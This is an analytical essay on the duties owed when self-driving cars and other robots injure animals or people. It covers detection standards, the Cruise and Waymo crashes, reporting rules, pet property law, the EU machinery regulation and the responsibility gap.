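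The duty should depend on what a company could reasonably have enabled its car to detect, judged partly by what competitors' cars can do. If it depended on what a particular car detects, there would be a serious objection that it could discourage companies from improving detection. A company that became responsible for hedgehogs as soon as its cars could detect them might prefer cars that can't. Under the reasonable standard, a company could not avoid responsibility by refusing to buy a cheap, reliable sensor.

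It can be fair to expect more of a robot than of a human driver, though some people disagree. Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who has worked with Nissan and Waymo, told Berk that we forgive individuals because they tried their best, but won't be as forgiving with a company, "and we probably shouldn't be". One good reason for the difference is scale. A driver who learns to check under her car protects the cats on her own street, but a company can install the same check in every car it runs. If the check costs £500,000 to develop and saves 100 cats a year for five years, it costs £1,000 per cat saved. That figure would halve if the fleet doubled and saved twice as many cats.

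A stronger objection is that if robotaxis crash much less than people do, keeping them off the road for a year to perfect their detection of ducks might lead to more human deaths. But this objection applies only to measures that cause a delay. Waymo could have kept carrying passengers while it worked on making its cars remember animals underneath them.

The duty is also less demanding than a duty to rescue, since it doesn't require Waymo to search for lost cats. Waymo's own car ran over KitKat, and most people think killing an animal needs a stronger justification than failing to save one.

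### A fair standard of detection

Braking for an animal can be dangerous, but detecting one isn't dangerous in itself. Margines's reason may therefore justify ignoring a chipmunk that the car has detected, but it can't justify making no effort to detect chipmunks. Detection does cost money and produce false alarms. Musk mentioned that seams of tar make grey kittens harder to pick out. If a car passes 10,000 seams for every kitten and mistakes 1% of the seams for kittens, it will have 100 false alarms for each real kitten. Braking hard every time would endanger people, but slowing down a little usually wouldn't.

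A fair standard could depend on size, because size affects how easily a sensor picks up an animal and how much danger a collision creates for people. It doesn't measure how much the animal matters. One possible version for cars would be:

| Animals | What the car should detect | What it should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Deer, kangaroos | The animal, from beyond braking distance, day and night | Brake or steer away, since people are in danger too |
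| Dogs, cats, foxes | The animal at town speeds, day and night, and any that goes under a stopped car | Brake if the traffic behind allows; don't set off until the animal is clear |
| Ducks, hedgehogs, squirrels | The animal at low speeds, if current sensors can do it reliably | Slow down or move over within the lane if this adds almost no risk |
| Toads, small birds | Warning signs, known crossings and nesting places | Slow down or take another route in season |
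| Insects | No individual animals | Nothing for individual insects |

The requirement should be strictest for a stopped car, because waiting ten more seconds at the kerb puts almost nobody at risk. This requirement would also protect a child who had crawled under the car. At higher speeds, the duty weakens as the danger to people grows. The categories treat a rat like a squirrel and a stray cat like a pet, which should reduce the bias that worries Singer. The standard would change over time with costs, so hedgehogs would move up a row once ordinary sensors could reliably detect them at higher speeds.

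Recent official documents are far less detailed. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), detects when its cameras' view is impaired. According to OKDIARIO, the agency's July 2026 letter to Tesla covers glare, fog and dust in nine crashes and doesn't mention pets. The investigation doesn't cover the Austin robotaxis. The agency's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking requires tests with vehicles and dummy pedestrians, not animals. The accident-avoidance provision in Germany's Road Traffic Act doesn't specify which animals a car must be able to detect. Rules for these vehicles vary widely, so some other country or state may have set a standard for animals.

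After KitKat's death, Jackie Fielder, who represents the district on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, called on the state to let each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars. Cummings thought this would be a "bureaucratic nightmare". It would also not protect cats in counties that allowed the cars. Cummings raised a more useful question, which was whether Waymo had adequately trained its computer vision on cats, dogs and small children, by day and by night.

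A regulator could require a company to test how well its cars detect animals before it runs them after dark. Australia already makes users of the Felixer measure its mistakes in photo-only mode before they load any poison. A robotaxi company could drive its cars past dummy cats and hedgehogs on a dark test track, hide one under a parked car, and publish how often the software detected each dummy and what the car did next.

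## What is owed after a robot has caused harm

Better sensors will prevent some collisions but not all. When a robot does hit someone, the people who run it have a duty to stop it, help the victim, report the event truthfully, explain it to the people affected, compensate for the loss, and change the design to make a repeat less likely.

An injured pedestrian can claim all of these, and people can owe some of them to an injured dog even though it can't claim anything. The dog benefits if the car stays still and somebody takes the dog to a vet, whether or not it understands why. An explanation helps only a listener who can understand it, so a company can owe one to the dog's owner or the public but not to the dog. Surgery can compensate the dog for a broken leg, but money helps it only if the owner spends it on the dog's care.

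| Duty | To the injured animal | To its owner | To the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes, since moving again may injure it further | Yes, so that she can find it | Yes, for the safety of anyone nearby |
| Help | Yes | Yes, if she can't reach it herself | Hardly, apart from sparing bystanders distress |
| Report truthfully | No, though a report may protect other animals | Yes | Yes, mainly through regulators |
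| Explain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compensate | Yes, with treatment, if it survives | Yes, with money | Only for damage to public property |
| Change the design | Only if it may meet the robot again; otherwise to other animals | Yes, if she has other pets | Yes |

If the dog is a stray, it has no owner to insist on any of this. The company still has a duty to get it treated, but nobody is likely to enforce that duty.

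### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The engineering firm Exponent later found that the Cruise car had correctly detected and tracked her before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Exponent blamed the other driver for the first impact.

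The car then lost track of her. Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of her body, apart from her legs, was outside the view of its lidar. The car ran over her and stopped, but its software classified the frontal collision as a side collision. It was designed to pull over after a side collision, so it drove forward about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour with her underneath.

A self-driving car that has just hit a pedestrian and can't locate her should stay where it is until there is strong evidence that nobody is underneath, even though pulling over is usually sensible because it clears the road for other traffic, including ambulances.

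Staying still doesn't always help either. In November 2025, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. It stayed there until emergency crews lifted it, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026). A passer-by who heard screaming had called for help. Waymo said the passenger had opened the door while the car was going 35 miles per hour and tried to get out before it stopped. Even if that caused the accident, he needed somebody to check what was under the wheel and decide whether it was safe to move the car.

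Cruise had evidence of the dragging that night. The Autopian reports that a contractor at the scene noticed blood and skin on the road, which showed that the car had moved after hitting the woman. The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing.

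That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that was supposed to cover what happened after the crash, but again left out the dragging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but didn't correct the written account then or in a second report ten days after the crash.

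Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Cruise's later admission, in a criminal case, that it had provided a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

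California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise lost its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its workforce. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and entered a three-year agreement that requires a safety programme and annual reports to prosecutors. Cruise also settled with the woman, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million.

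The two federal fines punished Cruise for what its employees left out of their reports, not for hitting or dragging the woman. Prosecutors could charge Cruise with filing a false report because federal rules required a full account of the crash. A company breaks no such rule if it gives a newspaper a misleading account of how its car killed a cat, although the cat's owner may depend on that account just as much.

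### The Waymo crash in Santa Monica

Waymo handled the aftermath better when one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The most reliable account so far is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary findings of the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The empty car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was travelling at 17 miles per hour. The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once.

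She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it waited for the police.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that it contacted NHTSA the same day. It also says that the car slowed to under 6 miles per hour before hitting her, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. That would be a large difference, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 miles per hour as at 6. But the NTSB hasn't published an impact speed or a probable cause.

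Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, objects that a careful human driver would have slowed down during the chaotic school drop-off or taken another route. Missy Cummings wants Waymo to release its video, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026).

Waymo's own figures support Koopman. If a car brakes equally hard over the same distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 miles per hour to 6 reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that starts at 15 has a squared speed of only 225, so it would stop before reaching the girl. Slowing from 17 to 14, as the human driver in Waymo's model does, reduces the square by 93. A driver who braked that late but was travelling at 10 would hit her at under 3 miles per hour. The calculation is simplified, partly because the girl would have been somewhere else when a slower car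 arrived, but it shows how a cautious driver with ordinary reflexes could do better than a fast-reacting machine.

The crash happened in a 25-mile-per-hour zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. It might have been, but it had just turned at a stop sign and could have accelerated after leaving the slower zone.

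NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school, whether Waymo's cars keep to speed limits there, and how the company responded after the impact. It also asked Waymo to explain the decisions that led to the collision. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but appears to omit the answers. Waymo may have answered the agency fully, and companies may have good reasons to keep some technical details confidential, but parents at the school can't judge the explanation until Waymo or the agency publishes it.

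Waymo's experience with school buses shows why a company also has to check that a design change works. In December 2025, it recalled more than 3,000 cars to fix software that could make them drive past stopped buses with flashing red lights. The following month, Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that with such patches the fleet "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had failed, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the installation was complete. Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

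After KitKat's death, nobody opened a federal investigation into why the car moved. Waymo expressed sympathy and said it would donate to a local animal organisation in his honour. The donation may help other animals, but it doesn't address the fault that killed him. Mike Zeidan, the shopkeeper who looked after KitKat, told KQED (2025) that he wanted the company to make its cars safer for animals and people, and suggested putting sensors underneath.

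### Which collisions with animals count

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars. Since June 2025, they have had five days to report the most serious ones, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. They must report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

The order doesn't list animals among road users, so a collision with an animal usually has to be reported only if it causes enough property damage. A company must report hitting a moose if the collision wrecks the car's bonnet, but it need not report hitting a squirrel if the car is unmarked. A pet is property, but an ordinary cat might cost well under $1,000 to replace, so a company may not have to report killing one. Because companies can choose whether to report such deaths, federal records are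 a poor guide to how many animals these cars hit. The order also covers only motor vehicles, so it excludes pavement delivery robots.

California's rule was broader when KitKat died. It required manufacturers testing or operating autonomous vehicles to report within ten days any collision on a public road that damaged property or caused bodily injury or death. The rule set no minimum value for property damage, so a dead pet counted at least as damaged property. A dead raccoon would count only if "death" covered wild animals, which a company's lawyers would probably dispute.

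In Britain, section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires a driver to stop after an accident that injures a horse, cattle, ass, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog. The driver must give their details to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking, or else report the accident to the police within 24 hours. The Act doesn't require the driver to help the animal, and it doesn't cover cats. These limits make sense if the purpose is to let farmers and dog owners claim for a loss, but much less sense if it is to protect animals, since a cat can suffer as much as a goat. Since June 2024, owners in England have had to microchip their cats, so it is harder to argue that drivers can't trace a cat's owner.

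New York's law comes closer to imposing a duty to the animal. A driver who injures a horse, dog, cat or cattle must stop, try to find the owner or an officer, and take reasonable steps to get the animal "necessary attention". This duty applies even if the animal has no market value.

### Why the law prices a pet as property

Courts in the United States usually treat a pet as property because an animal is not a legal person, and only a legal person can own things or bring a claim. The right to sue therefore belongs to the owner. If a driver carelessly kills a dog, the owner typically receives its market value, as they would for a bicycle. For an old mongrel, that is almost nothing, however much the owner loves it.

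Judges also worry that allowing one new kind of claim would lead to many others. In *Strickland v. Medlen* (2013), a family sued after a shelter worker mistakenly had their dog put down. The Texas Supreme Court refused to allow compensation for the dog's sentimental value, partly because Texas doesn't compensate people for losing the companionship of a brother or sister. That reasoning is consistent and reasonable, but Texas could also be consistent by compensating people for both losses.

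Some courts have let people seek more than the market value of a harmed animal. In *Kimes v. Grosser* (2011), a California appeals court allowed a man to seek the reasonable cost of treating his cat after someone shot it, although the cat had little market value. In 2025, a trial judge in Brooklyn let a woman seek damages for emotional distress after a driver killed the dog she was walking. The ruling was limited to people who were themselves in danger. Under Germany's civil code, animals are not things, though the rules for things mostly apply to them, and the cost of treating an injured animal isn't disproportionate merely because it considerably exceeds the animal's value.

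Property law can compensate an injured animal, as well as its owner, mainly by making the robot's operator pay for treatment. But if the operator owes only the animal's market price when it dies, the law creates a bad incentive. A robot that breaks a cat's leg might cost its operator $5,000 in vet's bills, while one that kills the cat might cost $50, so a company that cared only about damages would prefer the cat to die.

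### How the OECD's monitor recorded two deaths

The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. Its definition of an AI incident covers injury to people and harm to property, communities or the environment, but doesn't mention injury to animals. The reasoning in the monitor's entries is AI-generated, and the OECD says readers shouldn't report it as an official OECD view.

In OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat*, the software classifies the harm as "Psychological", on the grounds that KitKat's death can count as harm to the community, which loved him, and to the shop, which owned him. In OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Dog in San Francisco While in Autonomous Mode*, the software counts the dog's death itself as direct harm and classifies it as "Physical (death)".

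KitKat's death was as physical as the dog's, but a researcher who searched the monitor for physical harm would find the dog's death and not KitKat's. The reasoning in KitKat's entry also would not justify including a stray that nobody knew. The inconsistency probably arises because software fits each news story to a definition that wasn't written with animals in mind. The OECD could fix this by adding injury to animals to the definition.

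### Domestic animals in the EU Machinery Regulation

European product safety law already covers some animals. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery, which applies from January 2027, aims to protect the health and safety of people "and, where appropriate, of domestic animals". The earlier Machinery Directive had a similar aim, but the new regulation adds requirements for machines that move autonomously.

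Such a machine must either work in an enclosed area or have devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles wherever a collision could endanger people or domestic animals or make the machine unsafe to operate. A robotic lawnmower that could injure a pet rabbit therefore can't meet this requirement by detecting only people. If a manufacturer has reason to believe that a product breaks the rules, it must correct, withdraw or recall it. It must also inform national authorities if the product endangers people or, where appropriate, domestic animals. Danger to an animal can thus lead to a report and a design change, even if the animal is worth little as property.

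But the regulation has large gaps. It excludes ordinary road vehicles, weapons and most household appliances, so it wouldn't have protected KitKat. It also doesn't define "domestic animals" or "where appropriate". Cats and cows presumably count as domestic animals, but wild hedgehogs almost certainly don't, even though a mower blade would hurt them just as much. Many of the detailed requirements define danger in terms of people, so manufacturers have less guidance about animals.

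### When nobody seems to be to blame

All these duties seem to require somebody who is responsible for the harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that with machines that learn, there may be no such person:

1. We can fairly blame people for what a machine does only if they could have foreseen and controlled it.
2. A machine that learns while it operates may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen or controlled.
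3. The machine can't bear the blame itself.
4. Therefore, sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what the machine does.

Robert Sparrow makes a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets. Its commander didn't order the attack and couldn't have predicted it. Punishing the weapon would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

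Both arguments require too much foresight. Cruise could foresee that someone would eventually end up under one of its cars, even if nobody there could have predicted that a hit-and-run driver would throw a particular woman in front of a particular car. People at Cruise had also designed the car to pull over after a side collision. We blame a restaurant that leaves chicken in the sun even though it can't predict which customer will fall ill. We can likewise blame a commander for the risk she takes when she sends out a weapon knowing that it may attack people who have surrendered.

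Some real gaps may remain. Suppose a company tests a delivery robot thoroughly, but the robot misreads a very unusual scene and knocks over a cyclist. If no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, it would be unfair to call anyone there negligent. Such cases are probably rare now, because companies often fail to take precautions that outsiders can easily name.

### Repair without blame

Somebody may have a duty to repair a harm even when nobody is to blame for it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, but most of us think he should pay for the furniture, because the owner shouldn't have to bear the cost of saving him.

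The hiker chose to burn the furniture, whereas a robot company doesn't choose a particular collision. The argument for making the company pay therefore has to rest on the risk it creates:

1. A company that runs robots for profit exposes other people and animals to risk.
2. When the risk leads to injury, either the victim's side or the company has to bear the cost.
3. It is fairer for the cost to fall on whoever chose the risk and profits from it.
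4. Therefore, the company owes repair even if it wasn't at fault.

The public benefits from robotaxis too, so arguably it should share the cost. The company could pass some of it on by raising fares. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and injures 50 pets, and treating each costs $4,000. The total is $200,000, or a fifth of a cent per mile. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a duty to treat injured animals wouldn't threaten the industry.

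The law already requires compensation in some cases without proof of fault. In Germany, the registered keeper of a car is generally liable for injuries and damage it causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Under product liability law, the victim usually has to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Courts often reduce compensation when the victim was partly at fault. That seems fair to an owner whose dog is injured by a robot after she lets it off its lead beside a busy road, and she might have to pay part of the vet's bill. But the dog isn't at fault, so her carelessness is no reason to leave it untreated. The company could pay first and recover her share later.

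Another objection is that repair doesn't satisfy the desire for retribution. John Danaher has argued that when a robot kills someone, people will look for a person to punish and may find nobody who deserves it, which he calls the "retribution gap". Compensation doesn't fill this gap, and punishing an innocent engineer would only add another victim. However, people can still be held responsible for what they do afterwards. The software misjudged the collision in San Francisco, but people at Cruise wrote the reports, and prosecutors could hold the company to account for them.

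Companies might also start to treat compensation as a fee for running over animals. A fee of $50 per cat would give them little reason to spend money on sensors. Paying for one cat doesn't remove the duty to protect the next, and regulators would have to enforce that duty separately.

A company can help before it settles who was at fault. The remote assistant in Michigan called 911 within moments of the Santa Monica crash, before anyone had established its cause. If a car injures a dog, a remote assistant could call an animal hospital.
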